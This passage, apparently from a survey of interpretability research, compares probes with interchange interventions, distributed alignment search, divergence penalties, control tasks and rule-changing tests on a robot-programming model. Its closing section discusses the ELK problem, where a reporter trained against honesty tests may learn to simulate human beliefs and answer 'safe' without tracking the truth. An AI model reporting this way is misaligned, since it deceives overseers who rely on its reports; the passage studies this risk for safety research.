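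The 2021 paper also constructs a network in which a probe succeeds on information that the output does not depend on. For an input $(i, j, k)$, its three hidden units hold $i + j$, $i + j + k$ and $k$. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the network outputs only the second unit. A probe on the first unit recovers $i + j$ perfectly. On the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3. Swapping in the first unit's value from (4, 5, 6) changes that unit from 3 to 9, but the output stays at 6 instead of changing to the 12 that the algorithm predicts. The probe is still a clear case of extraction, because the network computed $i + j$ and the probe only returned it.

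The gap between probes and swaps also appears in trained networks. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge the logical relation between two sentences built from templates, and it reached 88.5% accuracy on a hard test set. An algorithm for this task first computes the relation between matching phrases, such as the two sentences' objects. Probes could recover the relation between the objects at nearly every location examined, but swaps on a million ordered pairs of sentences per location worked well at only a few. The best location was in the fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object.

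Geiger and colleagues then tested whether making information easier to probe also makes a network behave more like the algorithm. They trained an image network on grids of four handwritten digits, where the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. Each quarter of an early layer was meant to represent the digit in the same position. They compared ordinary training with a method that also trained linear classifiers to read each digit from its quarter and adjusted the network to help them. A third method trained the network to give the algorithm's output after swaps. The test grids contained digits in positions where they had never appeared during training.

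| Training | Accuracy on the task (training / test) | Interchange intervention accuracy (training / test) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% / 0.0% | 88.8% / 20.6% |
| With linear classifiers | 99.6% / 0.0% | 89.4% / 20.5% |
| On swaps | 99.6% / 93.9% | 99.0% / 94.9% |

Training the network to suit the linear classifiers barely changed its behaviour under swaps. The training columns are better evidence for this than the test columns, because the first two networks got every test grid wrong even without a swap.

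Swaps can also show where in a language model information becomes available. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) replaced the whole vector at the position where a model predicts the next token. Swaps in layers 0 to 2 never made the model give the source's answer. At the best layer, models with more than 160 million parameters gave it 92% to 98% of the time, close to their accuracy without intervention. Because the swap replaces the whole vector, this result shows by which layer the information has reached that position, but not how the vector stores it.

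### Learning which directions to swap

A finer test has to choose which part of the vector to swap, and networks often spread a variable over many units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with another network that decides whether two bits are both 1. It rotates the pair of bits by 20 degrees and outputs yes if the resulting values add up to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives the values −0.34 and 0.94, and (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. Swapping the first value from (1, 1) into (0, 1) gives a total of 1.54, so the network outputs no, although the algorithm would give yes because both bits would be 1. The swap fails because it uses the wrong coordinates. If we first rotate the values back by 20 degrees, the coordinates are the two bits themselves, and the same swap gives the right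 answer.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the coordinates. It rotates both activation vectors with a matrix $R$, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back:

$$\hat{h} = R^{\top}\big[(I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

$D$ is a matrix with ones on the diagonal for the coordinates to be swapped and zeros everywhere else. The network finishes its run from $\hat{h}$, and gradient descent adjusts $R$, but not the network's weights, until the output matches the algorithm's. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to swap. The restriction to rotations matters because an unrestricted map could make almost any algorithm fit.

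Geiger and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on two tasks, but further analysis found different kinds of information in the two networks. The first task was to decide whether $(w = x) = (y = z)$, that is, whether two pairs of symbols are both matched or both unmatched. The network represented "$w$ equals $x$" in a form that they could not break down into representations of $w$ and $x$, so it had computed the comparison. The second task depended on whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". The part of the network that seemed to represent entailment encoded the identities of the two words but not the relation between them. This is an example, in a trained network, of the case in the last row of the addition table. A perfect swap score therefore doesn't show whether a location holds a conclusion or only the information needed to compute it, which is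 the distinction that matters for a reader.

### States that no input produces

A swap combines parts of two runs, so it may put the network in a state that it never enters on its own. In the network with weights of 0.45 and 0.5, for example, the failed swap left the units at 0.45 and 0.5, a pair of values that no input produces. The network's response to such a state may have little to do with how it handles real inputs.

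Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, make this worry precise. If an edit is supposed to produce an activation of class $K$, the result $\hat{h}$ is divergent when

$$\hat{h} \notin \mathcal{S}_K$$

where $\mathcal{S}_K$ is the set of activations that real inputs of that class produce. Swaps easily create such states. Suppose the activations of a class fill a disc of radius $r$. If we combine the first coordinate of its rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point, the new point is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues proved that if one swaps coordinates exhaustively, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. They also measured divergence for three methods in common use, including DAS, and found it in all three.

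Divergence is harmless for many purposes if it does not affect the rest of the network. The simplest case is a change $v$ that the next weight matrix $W$ maps to zero, so that $W(h + v) = Wh$. Another case is a coordinate that affects the output only through its sign. A swap can combine it with values that never occur with it on real inputs, but the output stays the same if the sign does.

The harmful cases involve what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on real inputs but affect the output after an edit. In their example circuit, four activations feed three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The circuit outputs "class A" if the units' total is positive. The third unit receives $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$. The real activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B,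 so the third unit is inactive on all of them.

Adding the average difference between the classes to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The circuit now outputs "class A", as intended, but only because the third unit has become active. The edit therefore appears to confirm a hypothesis about how the circuit recognises class A, even though it works through a route that no real example of class A uses. An ordinary swap can also activate the third unit. Copying the second coordinate of (0, 1, 1, 0) into (1, 0, 1, 0) produces (1, 1, 1, 0), which gives the third unit an input of 1.

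An edit may also seem harmless in one setting and change the output in another. Grant and colleagues add a third possible answer, C, to the circuit, along with a context value that makes C more likely. On real inputs, the context value must exceed 1.25 before the circuit answers C, but after the edit 0.75 is enough. Testing only with low context values would miss this difference.

Their remedy is to add a penalty when training the alignment map. For each swap, they find real inputs whose variables have the values that the swap is supposed to produce, and average their activations to get a target $h_{CL}$. The penalty, called the counterfactual latent loss, is smaller the closer the edited activation is to this target:

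$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{CL})$$

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this penalty a small weight reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. Grant and colleagues then used artificial data with ten classes to test a modified penalty that applies only to the directions representing the algorithm's variables. They measured divergence by the earth mover's distance, the average distance the edited activations would have to move to match the natural ones. This distance was 0.032 with ordinary DAS and 0.007 with training on the modified penalty alone, and accuracy was above 99% with both. The maps with less divergence also worked better on classes they had not been trained on.

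The penalty makes edited states more natural with little downside, at least in simple settings. Grant and colleagues stress that a smaller divergence does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. They also have no general way to tell harmful from harmless divergence, because the distinction depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

Some experimenters check for divergence directly. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies how language models arrive at the confidence they state in their answers. After swaps and other edits, the activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, and their lengths were within the natural range. But two unedited activations already had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 in 95% of cases, so this measure could hardly have detected a problem. A comparison of two neighbouring token positions is more convincing.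 Their activations were equally similar to the originals before the swap (0.999), but a swap at one position recovered 24.3% of the stated confidence and a swap at the other recovered none, which general disruption of the model would not explain.

### The dispute over subspace patching

DAS raises a further problem because it searches for directions that change the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that it can find a direction that the network does not use. They illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

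$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output. With $x = 1$ as the base and $x = 5$ as the source, swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the swap had replaced the third unit's value. The difference between the inputs came from the first unit and reached the output through the second. Makelov and colleagues call such a result an interpretability illusion.

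Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences like "After Anna and Paul arrived, Paul handed a book to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that the model keeps track of whether that name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes the order of the names, first inside that MLP and then in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer adds to. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed, and how often the model then chose the wrong name. A figure above 100% means that the swap reversed the preference on average.

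| What the swap replaces | Preference removed | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| A learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of that direction read by three key attention heads | 127.5% | 63.1% |

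When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the MLP direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, most of the direction's effect disappeared. Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model. They could also find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. They therefore recommend running DAS on the residual stream and using other methods to test any direction it finds.

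Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the supposed illusion simply reflects how networks represent information. Real activations generally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so they think a good explanation can include those directions. They also note that the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, on a task where GPT-2 is right 91.6% of the time. They consider this a failure to find anything, since they got about 70% when they intervened on the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had argued that partial effects matter because several components often contribute to one signal, and three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

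The technical objection in Wu and colleagues' reply is that the third unit of the copying network, the one direction that everyone accepts, also fails the check for illusions. They split that direction, (0, 0, 1), into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the second part alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8, not to 5.

This calculation leaves the second part shorter than a unit vector, but Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction of length one. With the length corrected, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because the network's output depends on only one combination of the hidden units. The copying network therefore cannot show either that the check separates good directions from bad ones or that it wrongly rejects good ones.

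Wu and colleagues have a stronger point about a second experiment, which used facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in that experiment on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so a direction that had only learned to return the source's answer would pass.

The latest contribution suggests that the training objective is much of the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, start from the observation that learned directions often change the output more than a swap of the whole state. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, $P$ a matrix whose columns span the swapped directions, and $w$ the gradient of the output. To a first approximation, the effect of swapping the whole state is

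$$w^{\top}\Delta = w^{\top}PP^{\top}\Delta + w^{\top}(I - PP^{\top})\Delta$$

The first term on the right is the effect of the swapped part, and the second is the effect of the rest. The part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. DAS usually trains with a loss that keeps falling as the effect grows, so it selects such parts. At the last state before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, swapping along a learned direction had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the training objective to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. This held at the last state across fourteen models.

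Swapping the direction alone removed 46.7% of the preference, while swapping the whole MLP activation increased it by 8%. If the approximation holds for GPT-2, the rest of the activation must therefore have an opposing effect of about 55 percentage points. Swapping only the direction disrupts a cancellation that occurs on every real input. This supports Makelov and colleagues' conclusion that the MLP as a whole does not carry the signal, whatever one calls the direction.

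A larger effect from swapping one direction than from swapping the whole state is not a reliable sign of an illusion. In the residual stream, swapping the learned direction had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state, yet both sides accept that the signal is there. In the copying network, swapping the disputed direction has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole state, so the comparison would not flag it.

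### Running the reader on the swapped state

None of these experiments involves a probe. To test a probe, the experimenter has to run it on the swapped activations and compare its answer with the network's output.

Suppose a layer of the three-number network holds $x$, $y$, $z$ and the partial sum $s = x + y$, and the rest of the network outputs $s + z$. Two readers answer the question "What is the sum of the first two numbers?" One returns $s$, and the other adds $x$ and $y$. The base is again (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6).

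| Swapped part | Network's output | Reader that returns $s$ | Reader that adds $x$ and $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| $s$ alone | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| $s$, $x$ and $y$ | 12 | 9 | 9 |

As in the three-bit example, only swapping the conclusion by itself distinguishes the readers. The network outputs 12 after either swap, so a high interchange intervention accuracy cannot show that the swap was narrow enough. In the entailment experiment, for example, the swapped part contained the ingredients.

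For a linear probe with weights $u$, a swap changes the answer by $u^{\top}PP^{\top}\Delta$, which one can calculate without running the network. The new answer need not match that of either reader. Because $s$ always equals $x + y$ on real inputs, a probe can divide its weight between $s$ and $x + y$ and still always be correct. The probe with the smallest weights computes $\tfrac{2}{3}s + \tfrac{1}{3}x + \tfrac{1}{3}y$. It answers 7 after a swap of $s$ alone, so it partly reads the conclusion and partly computes it from $x$ and $y$.

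Divergence is a problem for the reader as well as for the network. Real activations never include a layer with $x = 1$, $y = 2$ and $s = 9$, so a nonlinear reader trained on them may respond to it unpredictably. The counterfactual latent loss doesn't help, because it needs real inputs with those values and none exist. The experimenter can't choose a more natural state either, because no real input distinguishes the two readers.

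## Tests aimed at the probe: changing the rules it has to learn

To avoid unnatural states, Jin and Rinard leave the activations unchanged and train a second probe on them, with correct answers that follow rules the network has never encountered. The second probe should do as well as the first if the first computed its answers from a plain record of the input, but worse if the network had already computed those answers under the old rules.

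### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang had already compared probes with others trained on a different task. Their control tasks keep the inputs and the set of possible answers but replace the right answers with random ones. For part of speech, Hewitt and Liang drew one of 45 tags at random for each distinct word, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. There is no reason for a network to represent these tags, so a probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

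The table shows results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, an early network that represents words in context.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task, but it can memorise almost any set of tags. Selectivity can also change which layer ranks higher. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs 96.6%), but it is more selective on the second (31.4 vs 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that probes use a word's identity to help predict its part of speech.

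Two papers have questioned what the control score measures. A control task always gives a word the same tag, whereas an English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the task trivial and unlike natural language, since the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that success on a control task is due to the probe alone. Accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the target network had random weights, so the score also depends on the activations.

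High selectivity counts only against memorisation, but a probe can also succeed by applying a rule. This further limitation matters more for reader-side inference. It also weakens Barez and colleagues' view that high selectivity is a sign that the representation really encodes the property.

Suppose a probe has to predict where a robot is after following a program built from five instructions. A probe that has learned what each instruction does can compute the answer for programs it has never seen. That knowledge is useless in a control task, where every program has a random answer. There are 15,625 possible programs of six instructions, and learning the random answers to some of them does not help with the rest. The probe would therefore do well on the real task and badly on the control task, but so would a probe that read the robot's position from the activations. Jin and Rinard reject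 control tasks for distinguishing these two probes because random answers remove the structure that the first probe uses.

Researchers can design a control task to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to separate successful from failed hidden states. A probe could do this by inferring a state's position in the text and predicting that position's success rate. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which leaves each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels. Their area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5, was higher by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another. Position alone therefore cannot explain the probes' success. But because the shuffled labels are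 random within each position, a probe that worked out the answer from the question would also do better on the real labels.

### A robot's unseen states

Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on 500,000 random programs for a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. The robot can move forward, turn right, turn left, put down a marker or pick one up, and obstacles can block its way. Each training program had six to ten instructions. Before each program came five pairs of grids showing the world before and after the program ran, but never the grids in between. By the end of training, the model could write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

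The probes had to recover the states in between. As the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard recorded its activations at every instruction and averaged them over the layers to get a vector of 1,024 numbers. They also executed the instructions to find the robot's true state. From these vectors, they trained probes to predict which way the robot was facing, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. A probe's score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies (the cube root of their product).

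The model could not have memorised all these states. Every training program had at least six instructions, so the training text never showed the robot's state after any of the first five. The strongest probe still identified the robot's direction 87% to 89% of the time after one to five instructions.

Jin and Rinard call the rival explanation the syntactic record hypothesis. On this view, the activations hold only the starting grids and the instructions written so far, and the probe learns from its training labels to execute those instructions one by one.

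### Same activations, new meanings

To test the hypothesis, they kept the programs and the recorded activations but gave the instructions new meanings. They executed each program again from the same starting grids, which produced new intermediate states, and trained new probes to predict these from the original activations. They used two alternative sets of meanings:

| Instruction | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
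|---|---|---|---|
| `pickMarker` | pick up a marker | pick up a marker | turn right |
| `putMarker` | put down a marker | put down a marker | turn left |
| `turnRight` | turn right | turn left | move |
| `turnLeft` | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| `move` | move | move | turn left |

The new meanings are all operations the robot could already perform, and the robot still carries out the instructions in order. Under each set of rules, a probe that executes a record must therefore learn five meanings and apply them in sequence. With random labels, there would be no such meanings to learn. The syntactic record hypothesis predicts similar scores in all three columns of the next table, which gives the results for the robot's current state at the end of the model's training.

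| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every kind of probe did best under the original rules and worst under the adversarial ones. We would expect this order if the activations contain the robot's original state, as two short programs show. Suppose the robot starts facing north with nothing in its way.

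| Program | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight`, `move` | 1 square east, facing east | 1 square west, facing west | 1 square north, facing west |
| `turnRight`, `putMarker`, `move` | 1 square east, facing east | 1 square west, facing west | 1 square north, facing south |

A probe with a record of the instructions can learn any of the three columns. If a probe has only the original state, it cannot distinguish the two programs, so it must get at least one of them wrong under the adversarial rules. Under the flip rules, it can get both right by exchanging east and west.

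This shortcut also explains why the gap between the original and flip scores is so small for the stronger probes. Without obstacles, the flipped path is a mirror image of the original, so the probe has to swap east and west if the robot started out facing north or south, and north and south if it started out facing east or west. Choosing the right swap means combining the starting and current directions as in an exclusive-or, which a probe with a hidden layer can do but a linear probe cannot. The flip gap was 5.9 points for the linear probe and 1.7 for the probe with two hidden layers. Some gap should remain even for a very strong probe, because an obstacle may block the robot on only one side.

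### Changes during training

For the first half of its training, the model wrote highly repetitive programs. About a fifth of the way through, it always wrote nine `pickMarker` instructions, whatever grids it received. The probes scored high in this period because they had so few programs to learn, but the flip gap was close to zero. Jin and Rinard take this as evidence that the comparison discounts what the probe learns for itself.

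The case of the nine `pickMarker` instructions is a weak test, because that instruction means the same thing under both sets of rules. The next stage of training is more informative. The model's programs were now varied but still mostly wrong, and the gaps for both alternatives started near zero. The gaps became clearly positive as the share of correct programs rose from 25% to over 90%. If the original rules were just easier for a probe to learn, we would expect a gap as soon as the programs became varied.

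Over the second half of training, the linear probe's flip gap was closely related to the share of correct programs ($R^2 = 0.87$, p < 0.001). This is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests, because it comes from about ten snapshots of one training run, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will be correlated. For the probe with two hidden layers, the adversarial gap was not significantly related to the share of correct programs (p = 0.17).

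### Latent causal probing

The comparison is fair only if the new rules are no harder to learn than the old ones, which is doubtful for the adversarial rules. Four of the five instructions turn the robot under the adversarial rules, compared with two under the original rules. The two marker instructions in the original rules also affect none of the features that the probes predict. A probe that works out the robot's state from a record of the instructions therefore has more changes to track under the adversarial rules, so its score could drop even if the activations contain only that record.

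Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, set out conditions for a fair comparison. They start from a structural causal model, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In the robot's world, no arrows lead to the starting grid or the instructions. Each later state depends on the previous state and the latest instruction. The final state appears in the training text. The intermediate states are latent, meaning they help explain the text but never appear in it.

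They then extend the diagram to include the network and the probe. The rules of the robot's world now affect the probe's accuracy by three routes:

- The rules shape the text on which the network trains, and so its activations.
- The rules determine the labels on which the probe trains.
- The rules determine the labels on which the experimenter tests the probe.

Only the first route tells us about the network. Let $\text{acc}(A, B)$ be the probe's accuracy when the network has learned from text produced by rules $A$, and the experimenter has trained and tested the probe on rules $B$. If $M$ is the original set of rules and $M'$ the alternative, the contribution of the first route is

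$$\text{NIE} = \text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M', M)$$

where NIE stands for necessary indirect effect. Measuring it directly would mean training a second network in a world with rules $M'$, which is too expensive for large models. The original experiment instead kept the network and retrained the probe, which measures $\text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M, M')$. Jin and Rinard prove that if this difference is positive, the NIE is positive too, provided that $M'$ is a valid baseline:

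$$\text{acc}(M', M') \ge \text{acc}(M, M), \qquad \text{acc}(M, M') \ge \text{acc}(M', M)$$

These conditions require the alternative rules to be at least as easy as the original ones, both when the network and probe learn the same rules and when they learn different ones. The proof assumes that $\text{acc}(M, M)$ is greater than $\text{acc}(M, M')$. The second condition then makes it greater than $\text{acc}(M', M)$ as well, and the first condition gives the same result with the two sets of rules exchanged.

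The flip rules should satisfy both conditions, with near equality, because swapping left and right only mirrors the robot's world. A network trained in the mirrored world should do about as well as the original, apart from any effect of the order in which the text lists the squares. The adversarial rules have no such symmetry, and checking the first condition for them would require training another network. The small flip gaps are therefore better evidence than the larger adversarial gaps.

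The 2024 paper also tests whether what the network has learned extends to new cases. Several sets of rules can produce the same training text but different latent states. Suppose the text contained just one program, in which the robot puts down a marker and then turns right. The normal rules would produce the final grid, but so would rules under which `putMarker` sends the robot to a random square and `turnRight` brings it back, puts down a marker and turns it right. The robot's position after the first instruction would differ between the two sets of rules.

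Jin and Rinard call a latent state bound if the training text determines its value and free if it does not. Training a probe on bound states and testing it on free ones measures whether the activations extend the original rules to cases the text does not determine. In further experiments on the robot grid, they found evidence that the network represents the latent states and that its representations generalise to new sequences of actions. These experiments also need a baseline, because a probe that executes a record of the actions would generalise to new sequences too.

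### A record that includes the final grids

Even the flip comparison may favour the original rules, because they produced the final grids in the model's input. If the activations hold a copy of these grids, a probe could use the robot's final position to help infer where it was earlier. The copy would help less under the flip rules, so a gap could appear even if the network had not tracked the robot.

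Jin and Rinard ran a relevant version of the experiment, although they designed it to test whether the model can interpret programs without seeing the results. They replaced the final grids with empty ones and had the model process existing programs instead of writing its own. The flip gap for the current state fell to 0.4 points for the linear probe, 0.1 for the probe with one hidden layer and 0.2 for the probe with two. The adversarial gap remained between 7.0 and 12.5 points.

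Jin and Rinard see strong support for their view in the adversarial gap and in the linear probe's flip gap, which was small but grew as the model improved. For the state one step earlier, the linear probe's advantage on direction reached 3.1 points after five instructions. But the fairer of the two comparisons shows almost no gap for the stronger probes, as we would expect if the visible final grids had caused much of the gap in the other comparison. The training data also had no empty final grids, so the model may have become worse at tracking the robot. We cannot distinguish between these explanations with this experiment.

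### How much of the answer the network supplied

A clear gap under a valid baseline rejects the claim that the activations hold only a record. It does not show that they hold no record, or that a given probe ignores it. The scores for earlier and later states suggest that the activations contain a good deal of the record. These are the scores for the probe with two hidden layers:

| Robot's state | Original | Adversarial |
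|---|---|---|
| Two steps earlier | 85.4 | 83.1 |
| Current | 82.3 | 76.1 |
| Two steps later | 77.3 | 65.6 |

There was no reason for the network to compute the adversarial states, and the original states do not determine them. The probe must therefore have worked out many of the 83.1% of answers it got right from information about the instructions. A probe that can do this could have worked out most of the original answers too. The gap is wider for later states, where the model has not yet written the relevant instructions, so the activations can contain at most its plans.

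The differences between probes are also hard to interpret. After a single instruction, the linear probe identified the robot's direction 46.7% of the time, while the probe with two hidden layers did so 89.1% of the time. The network may store the direction in a nonlinear form, or the stronger probe may be combining the starting direction with the instruction. The drop under new rules is an average over many programs, so it cannot show which explanation is right for any particular answer.

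A decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes, helps to show what the gap measures. For a property $Y$ and activations $R$, the probe's expected loss is

$$\text{loss} = H(Y) - I(Y; R) + \text{the probe's approximation error}$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the property and $I(Y; R)$ is the information that the activations carry about it. Suppose the activations determine the starting grids and the instructions. These determine the robot's state under any of the three sets of rules, so the first two terms cancel each time. The remaining term measures how far the probe falls short of the best possible reader. The gap therefore reflects how much easier one answer is to get out of the activations than another.

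A strong enough probe would have no gap. In the earlier three-bit example, a flexible probe could learn any function of the two inputs perfectly, so changing the rule would not lower its score, even if the probe for the original rule just returned the stored exclusive-or. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the network has computed nothing.

### Domains and readers the method can test

Experimenters can change the rules only in a domain where someone knows them and can write down alternatives. Jin's doctoral thesis, *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language* (2024), which presents both techniques, attributes this control to the clean separation of form and meaning in programming languages. Natural language lacks this separation. The 2024 paper points out that it is hard to say what text would look like in a world where "dog" was an adverb.

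*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a check that needs no new rules. It calls a model of the world "learned" only if no function from the same simple class as the probe can compute it from the raw input. If the probe is linear, for example, no linear function of the input can give the same answer. This excludes some results that look impressive. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of some relations, such as which city is a country's capital, so a network that receives those counts need not have learned the relation.

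The check is easier to apply than a change of rules, but a network can pass it by computing only part of the function being probed. Suppose the input is two bits, $a$ and $b$, and a layer stores both bits and their product $ab$. The exclusive-or is not a linear function of the input, but it equals $a + b - 2ab$, which is linear in what the layer stores. By this standard the network has learned the exclusive-or, even though the probe computes the final weighted sum.

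Programming languages offer more rules to change than the robot's five instructions. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, changed the rules of a small version of C that has loops and conditions. In one variant, the plus sign means subtraction. They tested language models' answers rather than probes, giving eleven models the rules in the prompt and asking them to predict a program's final state. Accuracy reached 90% under the standard rules but fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when the rules changed and the programs became more complex.

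Such a drop would be hard to interpret if the reader were itself a language model. Jin and Rinard's probes started with no knowledge of what any instruction meant, so prior knowledge did not favor the old rules. A pretrained verbalizer would already know that a plus sign usually means addition, so it could do worse under the new rules even if it worked out every answer from a record of the input. The drop would then not be evidence about the target network. Researchers can instead test such a reader by pairing it with a target network that has learned different facts.

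## The worst-case objection: a reporter that learns to pass the test

In the experiments so far, nobody trained the probes to pass the tests. Jin and Rinard, for instance, trained their probes only to predict the robot's state and compared the rules afterwards. The Alignment Research Center wants tests that can be used during training to produce an honest reporter. Passing would then be weaker evidence of honesty, because training favours the way of passing that is easiest to learn, which may not be honesty.

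### The standard a test has to meet

The direct translator, which reports what the predictor computed, and the human simulator, which works out what a person would believe, give the same answers wherever people label the data correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a penalty that is higher for the human simulator. Training then selects the reporter $r$ that minimises

$$L(r) + \lambda R(r)$$

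where $L$ is the reporter's error on labelled questions, $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. If the labels contain no mistakes, the penalty alone decides between the two reporters.

Christiano and colleagues assess each penalty with a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a predictor and a bad reporter that the method would select. The breaker's case can be unlikely, as long as it is coherent and the reporter is clearly wrong about something the predictor represents correctly. They insist on the worst case because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI systems could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another.

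Most of the breaker's cases rely on comparing the complexity and computing time of two kinds of reporter. A human simulator needs a model of how people reason, which stays the same size however large the predictor becomes. A direct translator has to connect human concepts to the predictor's own variables, which can take more work as the predictor grows. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. The translation gets longer if the predictor represents molecules instead of solid objects, and longer again if it represents atoms or fields. For a large enough predictor, the human simulator could be both simpler and faster, so a penalty on complexity or computing time alone would favour it. A test meets the Center's standard only if no human simulator can pass it with less complexity or computing time than an honest reporter needs.

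### Rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's state

The crudest dependence test rewards a reporter if its answers change with the predictor's state, since only a direct translator would answer differently when the diamond is safe than when a hacked camera shows the same footage.

The Alignment Research Center received several versions of this idea in early 2022, when it offered prizes for solutions and got 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the predictor's state as a random seed. The reporter works out which situations a person would consider possible after seeing the footage, then uses the state to pick which one to describe. Its answers vary with the activations, but the variation has nothing to do with where the diamond is. If simulating a human takes much less computation than translating the predictor's state, this reporter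 also takes less computation than translation.

### Penalising late-computed variables

The predictor computes the diamond's location before it computes its final output, the predicted footage. A direct translator can read the location, but a human simulator has to read the footage. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising a reporter for all the computation needed to produce the activations it reads.

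By itself, this penalty would push the reporter towards the earliest activations, from which it could recompute everything else. They therefore also penalise the reporter's own computation. In their pseudocode, the predictor builds its state step by step from random noise, and the reporter receives this noise instead of the finished state. To use a later variable, the reporter must first compute the variables that lead to it, and the penalty is its total computing time.

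Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can answer as soon as it reaches the theft. The human simulator must continue until it has computed whether the screen rips, because that determines what a person will believe.

In other cases, it becomes clear what a person will believe before it becomes clear what is true. Suppose the robber first tampers with the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. At the moment of tampering, the theft is still undecided, but a person will certainly believe the diamond is safe. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or a person will believe so. This shortcut gives correct answers on the training data, where people are right, but here the reporter answers "safe"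 without checking whether the theft happens.

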